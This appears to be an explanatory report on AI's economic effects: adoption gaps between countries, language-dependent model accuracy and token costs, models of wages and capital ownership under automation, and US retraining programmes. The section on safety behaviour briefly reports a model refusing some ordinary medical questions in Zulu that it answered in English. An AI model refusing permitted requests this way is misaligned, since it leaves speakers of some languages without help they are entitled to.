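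About two-thirds of the productivity gap between advanced and developing economies comes from lower adoption of AI, which governments can influence. Most of the rest comes from the mix of jobs, which usually changes slowly. The adoption gap is already small among some businesses. In a survey covering India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of small firms used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. The firms that did not adopt AI mostly cited a lack of information or money.

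But that survey covered only formal businesses with at least five employees. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in firms with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. Among larger firms too, the best-managed and most productive are the most likely to adopt AI, and in China they have also gained the most from it. Wider adoption could therefore narrow the gap between countries but widen the gap between businesses within them, especially if struggling owners get the same kind of help as their counterparts did in the Kenyan trial.

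## The same AI model in different languages

People with access to AI can still get a worse and more expensive service than others, because a model's accuracy and price depend on the language they use. A nurse who asks a question in Zulu may get a wrong answer from a model that answers the same question correctly in English. This difference in accuracy is now fairly small in the strongest models, but it is still large in many of the models that anyone can download for free.

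### Why accuracy differs

Language models learn mainly from text, and most languages have very little of it online. English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, while German makes up 6% and Fijian about 0.0001%. A language's number of speakers does not reliably predict its share. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but it probably makes up little of the models' training data because much of the Philippine internet is in English.

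*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested how closely models' performance in a language follows the amount of text in that language. In the study, 53 models translated English sentences into 29 other languages and back, and three models judged how much of the meaning survived. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score on the harder sentences was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Across all 29 languages, the scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. Languages with little text also tend to differ more from English, which could explain part of the correlation, but it was just as strong among Indo-European languages alone.

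After a model has learned from web text, developers train it further on example answers and people's ratings, and then test it. According to Burkert and colleagues, who studied 30 languages, only ten, including English, get dedicated training and testing of this kind from every major laboratory. Korean is one of the ten and Czech is not, although Czech has more text in the web archive Common Crawl. The study does not show how much difference this training makes, because most of the languages that get it also have plenty of text.

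The effect of language also depends on the task. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.0 could sort texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation was harder because the model had to write the language as well as understand it.

### Tokens and the price of a sentence

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The tokenizer's list of tokens is built from sequences that were common in its own training text, so a common English word is usually one token, while a word in a language that was rarer in that text may be split into many. Developers charge by the token, and they also use tokens to measure a model's context window, which is the amount of text it can hold at once.

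Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language. At $1 per million tokens, processing 10,000 such sentences costs $0.20 in English and $0.60 in the other language. A context window of 120,000 tokens holds 6,000 sentences in English but only 2,000 in the other language. In general, if a language takes r times as many tokens as English, the same content costs r times as much to process, and 1/r as much of it fits in the context window.

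Marathi, a major Indian language, has a ratio of exactly 3.00 on the tokenizer of DeepSeek's current models, as Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, found by comparing 2,009 professionally translated sentences. They also estimated what a company would pay each month to run a customer service chatbot that handles 100,000 chats, at list prices from November 2026:

| Language | GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | DeepSeek flash | Sarvam 105B (India) |
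|---|---|---|---|
| English | ₹9,400 | ₹6,800 | ₹3,600 |
| Hindi | ₹14,900 | ₹19,100 | ₹4,700 |
| Marathi | ₹17,100 | ₹20,400 | ₹5,000 |
| Odia | ₹47,300 | ₹37,900 | ₹5,100 |

DeepSeek's model is cheaper than OpenAI's in English but more expensive in Hindi and Marathi, so a buyer who compares only prices per token could choose the one that costs more in those two languages. The estimates are based on chats of the same length and don't measure the quality of the answers. Arimbur and colleagues work for a company that has developed its own tokenizer for Indian languages.

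An unfamiliar script partly explains high ratios. In *Inherited Weights* (2026), Câmara compared translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found a ratio of 6.8 for Amharic, which has its own script, on the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced in 2024. But Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with many accents, had a ratio of 3.1, compared with 1.4 for Swahili. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yoruba had the highest ratio on that tokenizer. These results suggest that accents and the amount of Yoruba in the tokenizer's training text also matter.

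Even a moderate difference in token counts can become expensive when an AI agent works on a long task and resends the whole history to the model at every step. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) simulated this for French, assuming that it needs 1.41 times as many tokens as English. The French session filled a 128,000-token window at step 19, while the English one lasted until step 26. Google doubles the price per input token of one Gemini model when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. The French session reached this limit 12 steps before the English one, and during those steps it cost 2.8 times as much.

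### A medical test in nine languages

Mistakes caused by language matter most where a wrong answer can injure someone. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages (English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu). The items were multiple-choice exam questions, questions about whether one medical statement followed from another, and questions that required a written answer. Two medical experts fluent in English and the target language checked every translation.

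On the first two kinds of item, average accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The averages hide large differences between models, as the results for one set of exam questions show:

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|
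| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 97% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99% | 89% | 79% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (medical model) | 89% | 55% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | 85% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 | 76% | 43% | 23% |

The scores move in steps of 1.33 points, which implies only about 75 questions per language, so small differences mean little. But Qwen2.5's score in Zulu is about what random guessing would achieve. HuatuoGPT-o1 also did poorly in Zulu despite its extra medical training. It nearly matched GPT-5.4 in English but scored half as high in Zulu.

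The first three models in the table are proprietary, meaning people can use them only through the developer or its partners. Across all the multiple-choice and statement items, the five proprietary models tested were 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages. For Qwen2.5, the difference was 26.8 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the open models, which date from 2024 and 2025, because three of the proprietary ones came out in 2026. But age is not the whole explanation, since OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, also had a small gap.

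This is a problem for the cheap, offline tools that the World Bank hopes will help poor countries. A clinic without a reliable connection has to run a downloadable model, and these models have the largest losses in African languages. A clinic that can pay for a proprietary model and stay online may notice little difference between Swahili and English.

The written answers showed a similar pattern. Across ten models, 10% of answers in English scored below 3 out of 5, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu, often because of wrong medical terms or poor grammar. These figures are less reliable because another AI model did the scoring. Chen and colleagues compared its scores with those of medical experts in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, but not in Swahili or Zulu, and found close agreement only in Thai.

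Safety behaviour also varies by language. OpenAI's older GPT-4o, for instance, refused to answer 2% of the open-ended medical questions in Zulu and none in English.

### Newer models have narrowed the gap

In *M-GATE*, the average translation score for the ten least-supported languages rose from 0.33 among the earliest models, released in 2024, to 0.51 among those of mid-2026. The average for the nine best-supported languages other than English rose from 0.82 to 0.85, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. Scores in the best-supported languages had little room to rise, but the improvement in the least-supported languages is substantial, and the best recent models score about 0.74 in them.

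Token costs have fallen less evenly. The ratio for Hindi dropped from 4.8 with OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer to 1.6 with its 2024 tokenizer, and the ratio for Odia dropped from 12.5 to 5.0. The ratio for Santali, which millions of people in eastern India speak, rose from 12.8 to 13.7. OpenAI was still using the 2024 tokenizer for its GPT-5 models.

### Does language hold back the use of AI?

If AI works badly in a language, its speakers have less reason to use it. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, estimated that 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language has little digital text, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Many of these countries are also poorer and have less electricity and internet access. After adjusting for these differences and for age, the study estimated that use there would have been about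 12.1% without the language barrier. Language would then account for roughly a fifth of the gap.

The estimate is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from 10.4% to 13.8%, and under two of the four statistical methods, the results were consistent with language having no effect. Misra and colleagues also gave each country a single main language. They counted Kenya, Nigeria and Haiti as countries with a well-supported language, although many people there mainly speak Swahili, Hausa or Haitian Creole. Such errors probably shrink the measured difference between the two groups of countries, so the true effect could be larger.

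In the IMF study of Claude conversations, Fan and Nguyen examined what helps AI use spread beyond well-paid professions. They found that their concentration index fell faster in countries where English is an official language, by an extra 0.004 per three-month period. This effect is small. At that rate, it would take about 30 years for the index in a country with official English to fall further than in a similar country without it by 0.49, the current difference between Tanzania and the United States.

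They suggest that models give better answers about local conditions in these countries because laws, school curricula and business documents there are in English, and so appear in the training data. A shopkeeper in Ghana, for example, might get more accurate advice on registering a business than one in Mozambique. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The result held after controls for income, internet use, regulation, inequality and the size of the service sector, which account for the possibility that English-speaking countries were richer or better connected. It also held without the United States, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Even with these controls, the model explained only 14% of the variation in how the index changed.

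They did not control for education or for how well people speak English. Where schools teach in English, more clerks and shopkeepers can use a model in English, the language it handles best, so AI could spread among them even if the model's training data included no local laws. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking models about local rules in countries with different official languages and comparing the accuracy of the answers.

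The result could also arise because Anthropic withholds rare tasks. As a country's conversations increase, more tasks pass the privacy threshold, and the index can fall without any change in what people do. If Claude's use grew faster in English-speaking countries, this could produce at least part of the effect. Fan and Nguyen did not control for the number of conversations.

### Building AI for local languages

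Local projects can reduce these disadvantages, but a tool built for some languages can be worse for others. The first tokenizer from the Indian company Sarvam AI had a token ratio to English of 1.07 for Marathi, but 7.4 for Urdu and 11.8 for Santali. Its later tokenizer, with nearly four times as many different tokens, has ratios between 1.2 and 2.5 for all 25 Indian language varieties tested. That is why the customer service chatbot costs only slightly more in Odia than in English on Sarvam's model. The price does not show what Sarvam spent on development.

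A tokenizer may need only a modest amount of text in a language to handle it well. When Serval, whose company has built a French tokenizer, raised the French share of the training text from zero to 25%, the ratio for French fell from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it to 75% brought little further benefit and increased the number of tokens for English by 3.8%. Improving a finished model is harder because a new tokenizer requires retraining at least part of it. Adding 24,000 French tokens to an existing tokenizer reduced its ratio for French only from 1.56 to 1.43.

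Speech matters for people who cannot read well, such as some users of GiveDirectly's chatbot in Rwanda. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a project that provides open speech data and models for languages with few recordings, tested synthetic speech by having software transcribe it and counting the wrong words. Gemini's speech had a word error rate of 3.9% in the African languages it officially supports and 40.6% in others. Some errors may come from the transcription software, which could also be weaker in rare languages. In the same project, models trained on a single language did substantially better on one measure than larger multilingual ones.

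Much of the cost of these projects is skilled labour. *HealMed* took two years and 23 medical experts to produce 8,000 checked translations, enough to test a model but far too few to train one. Reliable translations need expert checking even when the machine's draft looks good. Experts rated the drafts' accuracy at an average of more than 4.7 out of 5, but their corrections still changed models' measured accuracy in Zulu by an average of 5.8 points, up in some cases and down in others.

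Maltese has one of the smallest shares of web text in *M-GATE* but scores about 0.74 for translation, compared with about 0.30 for Quechua and Guarani. Burkert and colleagues attribute its score to carefully prepared translations and long-term institutional investment, which Maltese receives as an official language of the European Union.

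## Who receives the income if machines can do most work

Most people live mainly on what they earn from work, so AI's effects on a group have depended largely on the jobs its members do. If AI and robots could do nearly all paid work, who owned them would matter much more. This is a scenario, not a forecast, although some AI developers expect AGI within a few years. Several economists who have modelled this scenario expect owners to receive most of the income, but they disagree about whether workers would end up poorer than today.

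The income of a person or a country has two parts:

income = wages × work + return × capital

Capital means anything productive that people can own, such as a lathe, an office building or a data centre. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts capital's historical share of income in rich countries at 20% to 40%, with the rest going to people for their work.

### A race between automation and capital

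*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do the tasks that need less than a certain amount of computing, and that limit rises over time. Producing anything takes many kinds of task, and more of one cannot easily make up for too little of another. For example, a restaurant with robot cooks can serve only as many guests as its waiters can handle.

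Automation therefore pushes wages in both directions. The waiters become more valuable when meals are plentiful, but the former cooks may now compete with them for work. More capital raises wages as long as people still have tasks that machines cannot do. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, output is

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of productivity. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. The formula applies until Φ reaches K/(K + L). After that, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, some people do the same tasks as machines, and a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital.

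Their starting values (A = 0.5, L = 1, K = 4.6 and Φ = 0.608) give the following wages, with the starting wage set to 100:

| Tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays the same | Wage if capital doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 |

Doubling the capital stock protects workers when machines can do 80% of tasks, but not when they can do all of them. At full automation, total output is 1.31 times its starting level if capital stays the same and about 2.4 times if it doubles. The wage is 36 in both cases, so capital owners receive all the additional income from the doubling.

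Korinek and Suh simulate four paths over time:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow nearly as fast as output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
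| Bout of automation | A sudden wave, then slow progress on harder tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, machines can eventually do all of them and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh think a limit is plausible because the brain's computing power is finite. If there is no limit, wages depend on the speed of automation. With the values they chose, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and stop growing if the rate exceeds 18%. These figures depend on how productive capital is assumed to be, so they don't show how fast a real economy could safely automate.

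A collapse in wages need not be permanent, even under full automation. Wages then equal the economy's overall productivity (A), so they would rise again if AI researchers kept increasing it.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about what workers would earn. He assumes that AGI can do all useful work if it has enough computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Compute is still limited at any moment, so using it for one job leaves less for others. A person who does a job therefore frees compute for other uses, and employers would pay up to the value of that compute. They would not pay more because AI would then be cheaper.

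Some work might stay with people. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as energy production and science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. An economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, so AI eventually does all of it. Growth does not require more supplementary work, and some of that work may never be worth the compute to automate. But these jobs cannot pay more than the ceiling either, so their wages stop rising with the economy.

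In this model, the labour share falls towards zero even if total wages do not fall. If H is the compute needed to replicate everyone's work and Q is the compute in the world's machines, then the labour share is at most

H / (Q + H)

Workers' maximum share of income depends on how the computing power needed to do all human work (H) compares with the computing power available (Q). Workers receive at most half of all income when the two are equal, and at most 1% when Q is 99 times H. Computing power could take a long time to grow that much. By Restrepo's figures, all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and one human brain the equivalent of at least 10¹⁶, so eight billion brains equal at least 80,000 times today's computers. But if AI can do a job with much less computation than a brain uses, H is smaller, and both wages and the labour share will be lower.

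Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way. If they could produce more there than they earned outside, a competitive economy would already employ them that way. The argument fails if people in the zone need land, energy or other scarce resources that AI companies also want. Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of many of these resources.

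The two models produce different results mainly because they start from different economies. Before AGI, workers in Restrepo's model have no computing capital, so they lose nothing by doing without it. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model start with 4.6 units of capital each, and their wages depend on it. A lorry driver today earns a wage partly because the lorry is useless without a driver. Once lorries drive themselves, their owners have no reason to lend them to people in a zone without AGI. Real workers use a lot of equipment they don't own, so their wages are less safe than Restrepo's argument suggests.

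His result also concerns the total, so individual workers could still lose heavily. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, each advance can eliminate a kind of work all at once. People whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn high wages until AI learns the last of those tasks, and then their pay drops suddenly.

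### A two-country example

The effect on a country depends on how much AI capital its people own. Suppose countries A and B each earn 100, of which 60 comes from work and 40 from capital. AI then doubles world output from 200 to 400. Workers receive 80 of this and owners of old capital another 80, both split equally between the countries. The other 240 goes to the owners of AI capital, 90% of which belongs to people in A.

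| Income from | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Old capital | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| AI capital | 0 | 216 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | **100** | **296** | **100** | **104** |

B is 4% richer, but its workers have lost a third of their income. A's workers have lost just as much. Making up the workers' loss would take 9% of A's income from AI capital, but 83% of B's. If people in B owned less than about 8% of the world's AI capital, B as a whole would be poorer than before.

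B would not gain much from hosting data centres. If half of the AI capital were in B, its gross domestic product, which counts what a country produces, would be 200. Its people would still receive only 104, because most of the profits would go to owners in A. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a similar outflow, in which users pay a foreign AI developer a licence fee and deduct it from their taxable profits, so the income also escapes local corporate tax. Robots are easier to tax because they operate in one place.

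### Who owns AI capital now

Chips are the easiest part of AI capital to count. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI, whose data do not cover every owner.

The United States has 75% of AI computing power, China 15%, the European Union less than 5% and everyone else about 5%, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. Together, the United States and China have about the same share as country A in the example. China may find it hard to increase its share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, partly because of American export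 controls.

These shares are only a rough guide to who receives the income. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a company based in one country may build data centres in another, and its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips. A pension fund in Japan or Norway can also own Microsoft stock and receive part of the company's profits.

Some developers of leading models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of the computing capacity they use, so much of what their customers pay goes to the companies that own the chips. Model development is at least as concentrated by country as chip ownership. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train those models.

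Within the United States, most company shares belong to a small part of the population. Trammell and Patel give the distribution of publicly traded shares among households in 2023, which can be applied to country A's AI income of 216:

| American households by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock | Portion of 216 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 117 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 84 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 13 |
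| Poorest 50% | 1% | 2 |

If A's AI capital were distributed this way, the richest 1% would receive more from it than the whole country earned before. The poorest half would receive about 2, far less than the 20 that A's workers lost. Wealth is more unequal than income in every country with records, not only in the United States.

### Inequality after full automation

In their essay, Trammell and Patel respond to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because capital has needed workers to operate it. A taxi company with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh car. As the rich buy more equipment, each piece earns less, and employers compete for people to use it, which raises wages. But if cars drive themselves, the eleventh can earn fares like the other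 ten, and this check on inequality disappears.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is about 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If almost all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to rise further, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which do not become more productive when companies automate. They suggest the Gini coefficient for income could reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

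Inequality could then keep growing for generations. If two families started with equal wealth, and one's grew by 18% a year and the other's by 15%, the first would have 3.6 times as much after 50 years. The rich may be able to earn higher returns because some of the fastest-growing companies take money only from large private investors. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

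These are claims about relative income. Trammell and Patel accept that people might still work, perhaps for very high wages. Everyone could be richer than today even as income inequality grew.

Critics have objected to the essay's economics and to what it leaves out. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) examines its claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that only a global tax on capital could then contain inequality. He finds the argument easy to lose track of because it combines several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and whether investors earn different returns. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the key assumptions in debates like this one are often unstated and sometimes false.

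The essay assumes that today's owners would keep control of their wealth. A reader commenting on the essay argued that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, which AI systems would understand better than people do, so AI systems could end up owning nearly everything. Even the heirs of the rich would then lose out. Nobody can test this yet, but it shows that the essay's conclusion depends on laws and institutions as well as on how well machines replace workers.

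### The route that poorer countries could lose

Country B in the example starts as rich as A, but most countries with little AI capital are much poorer. Their main advantage in trade is often cheap labour. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how a technology that makes the world richer can make such a country poorer. In their model, world output is

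Y = K^α · L^(1 − α)

where K is capital, including the skills of trained workers, L is unskilled labour and α is the share of income that goes to capital. A labour-saving technology raises α. Suppose there are 2 units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output grows by 7%, but wages fall by 11%. A country with nothing to sell but labour loses 11% of its income. If there were 10 units of capital per worker, the same change would raise wages by 5%, because labour would be scarce enough for the gain in output to outweigh labour's smaller share.

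When winners and losers live in the same country, its government can compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that there is no world government to do this when the winners live abroad. The danger is greatest for countries that pay for imported food with export earnings. If export prices fall far enough, some workers there may no longer earn enough to live on.

Poorer countries could also lose a proven way to become rich. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to specialise in growing rice. It chose manufacturing instead, starting with simple goods made by cheap labour and moving on to more complex ones. Exports paid for imports and provided jobs and tax revenue while workers and firms learned new skills. If robots and AI can make the simple goods more cheaply, a country may never be able to start this process. Mexican exports fell as American factories installed robots,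 which suggests that the danger is real, although Mexico's total job losses are uncertain.

Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by importing machines and know-how to make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel similarly conclude that if production no longer needed workers, countries' relative incomes would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with.

Workers' losses in Korinek and Stiglitz's model may be temporary. Labour-saving technology also makes capital more profitable, so people accumulate more of it, and if labour is the only other input, wages eventually rise above their earlier level. But if production also needs scarce land or minerals, the owners of those resources may take the gains, and workers may be worse off permanently. The same is true if machines can fully replace workers. AI that helps less skilled people do more valuable work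 would instead raise the demand for labour, and Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that poorer countries look for such uses in farming and services.

### Governments that no longer need workers

Ownership could also affect how governments treat their citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments build schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If most revenue came from AI companies instead, governments would have less reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

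The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. In the mineral-rich Democratic Republic of Congo, an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

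A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on LessWrong that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. Drago and Laine also compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which are more alike, using research by Eibl and Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s, had long-serving autocratic rulers and later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

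This comparison suggests that resource income does not force a government to neglect its people. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat. They are more hopeful about democracies, citing a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but strong democracies did not.

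Trammell and Patel are more confident that democracy could survive. They argue that people can have political power without being needed for production, because they may still be able to cause a great deal of destruction. The reader who commented on their essay called this unconvincing, since a government that feared its citizens might try to control them more tightly instead of giving them a say.

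The intelligence curse applies most directly to countries that receive large revenues from AI. The government of country B would have few AI profits to tax, so it would still depend on its workers. It would have a strong reason to educate them, but their lower wages would bring in less tax revenue to pay for education.

### What could spread the income more widely

**Cheaper goods and services.** Workers can afford more on lower pay if prices fall enough. Suppose someone's pay falls from 60 to 40, and 30 of the original pay went on rent and food, whose prices stay the same. That leaves 10 for everything else, down from 30, so other prices would have to fall by two-thirds for that person to live as well as before. If rent and food became 20% more expensive, other prices would have to fall by 87%. The fall from 60 to 40 in the two-country example already allows for cheaper goods, because those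 figures measure output.

**Open models.** Anyone can download an open model and run it without paying its developer a licence fee. If a third of the 240 that goes to AI capital were profit from licensing models, competition from open models might shift that 80 to customers through lower prices. If the customers were split equally between the two countries, B's income would rise from 104 to 136, and A's would fall from 296 to 264. But B would still have to rent or buy chips. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn very high returns while it is scarce, and ordinary returns once companies have built enough of it.

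**Land and minerals.** AI needs energy, metals and sites for data centres, so countries that have them could gain. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil. However, Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5% of world income goes to the owners of natural resources. In the two-country example, that would be 20 out of 400, just enough to replace what B's workers lost if people in B owned all the resources. But foreigners own many of the resources in poorer countries, including about half of those in South Africa. Scarcity could also hurt workers. When Korinek and Suh assume that 10% of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, wages eventually collapse even in their business-as-usual scenario.

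**Demand for human work.** People may want human priests, judges or nurses even when machines can do the job. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that, with enough of them, wages could keep growing. Restrepo doubts that the preference would last, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. Drago and Laine accept that parents may always want human teachers, but ask who would pay for the schools. This demand would help people most where the owners of AI capital live and spend their money. A nurse or musician in B would have to emigrate or attract visitors to benefit from it.

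If companies take decades to adopt AI, capital has more time to accumulate and wages are less likely to collapse. Trammell and Patel cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median forecast for machines that could do all human work was just after 2100, though the survey predates the advances of 2026. Governments could also slow automation deliberately. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, limiting automation from year 14 onwards keeps wages growing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost everything the economy could have produced. Slow adoption in a poor country would do little for its exporters, because they would still have to compete with AI in the countries that buy their goods.

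## Support for people who lose work

People who lose their jobs to AI may need help long before machines can do everything. From 1962 to 2022, the United States offered retraining and income to people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition, under a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Those who retrained earned more for several years, but most eligible workers never used the programme.

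### Who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance

Workers who lost their jobs could claim Trade Adjustment Assistance only if the US Department of Labor had approved a petition about their plant. A group of workers, their employer, their union or a state career centre could file the petition. An investigator then decided whether imports had cut the plant's sales, whether the company had moved production abroad, or whether the plant was a supplier or customer of a firm affected in one of these ways. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone who lost a job at the plant within a period of about three years could claim. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) reports that petitions filed between 1974 and 2016 covered about 8.2 million workers, and that the department approved about 63% of the petitions.

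TAA paid for up to three years of training, at a median cost of $7,500 per person per year between 2001 and 2016. It also extended unemployment benefits, worth a median of $15,000 a year, while the worker stayed in training. The programme offered to cover 90% of the cost of looking for work in another area or moving for a job, but these payments made up less than 0.1% of spending.

Hyman cites an estimate that only 25% to 45% of eligible workers took up the offer. Some may never have heard that they qualified, because the department approved whole plants rather than individual workers. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that TAA spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 people between 2009 and 2022. That is about $27,000 each, so the programme was small because few people used it rather than because it gave them little.

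Congress let TAA expire, and the Department of Labor has not been allowed to investigate new petitions since July 2022. Workers who had qualified and lost their jobs by then can still claim training at any time in their lives. The programme's budget fell from $790 million in 2017 to $50 million in 2026, according to the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, which requests $29 million for 2027. Most of the requested money would be used to keep offices ready in case someone asks for help.

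People have kept applying anyway. By March 2025 the Department of Labor had 1,147 petitions that it could not investigate, covering 192,296 workers by the petitioners' estimates, according to its *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). Many of the petitions concern office work at companies such as Google, Wells Fargo and the call-centre operator Teleperformance.

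### What retraining achieved

People who choose to retrain may be more ambitious, or more desperate, than those who don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Hyman instead used the fact that some investigators approved petitions more readily than others. Two similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different decisions, depending on who handled their case. His study covered about 300,000 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia.

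Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and most of the rest from more time in work. But the yearly advantage shrank, and by the tenth year both groups were earning the same.

Hyman thinks the advantage faded because the new skills went out of date. It faded only in states where training was short, and most trainees took vocational courses, which tend to be shorter than college degrees. Between 2001 and 2007, the jobs that trainees most often prepared for included office clerk, computer operator and transcribing-machine operator. AI can now do much of this work. Someone who loses an office job today could also train for the wrong occupation, and AI may improve a lot before the course ends.

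The benefits of retraining also depend on whether employers are hiring. An earlier evaluation of TAA found little benefit, but it followed people who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. Many of those who retrained finished during the Great Recession, while people in the comparison group could have found work before it began.

More recent evidence suggests that retraining can help workers exposed to AI. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, examined 1.6 million periods of publicly funded training between 2012 and 2023. Training substantially raised the earnings of people from highly exposed occupations, compared with similar people who only got help looking for a job. However, the gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of staff. If AI reduces hiring in many occupations at once, retraining will probably raise earnings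 less than these results suggest.

### Wage insurance

TAA offered workers aged 50 and over an alternative to retraining. If they took a new job that paid less than the old one, the government made up half of the difference for up to two years:

yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

The total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year. Someone who had earned $50,000 and quickly found another job would have received:

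| New pay | Yearly payment before the limit | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 (limit reached after one year) |

Hyman and colleagues studied wage insurance by comparing workers just over and just under 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which could have drawn some of the older group out of work. To remove this effect, the researchers subtracted the difference between the same age groups among workers whose TAA petitions had failed.

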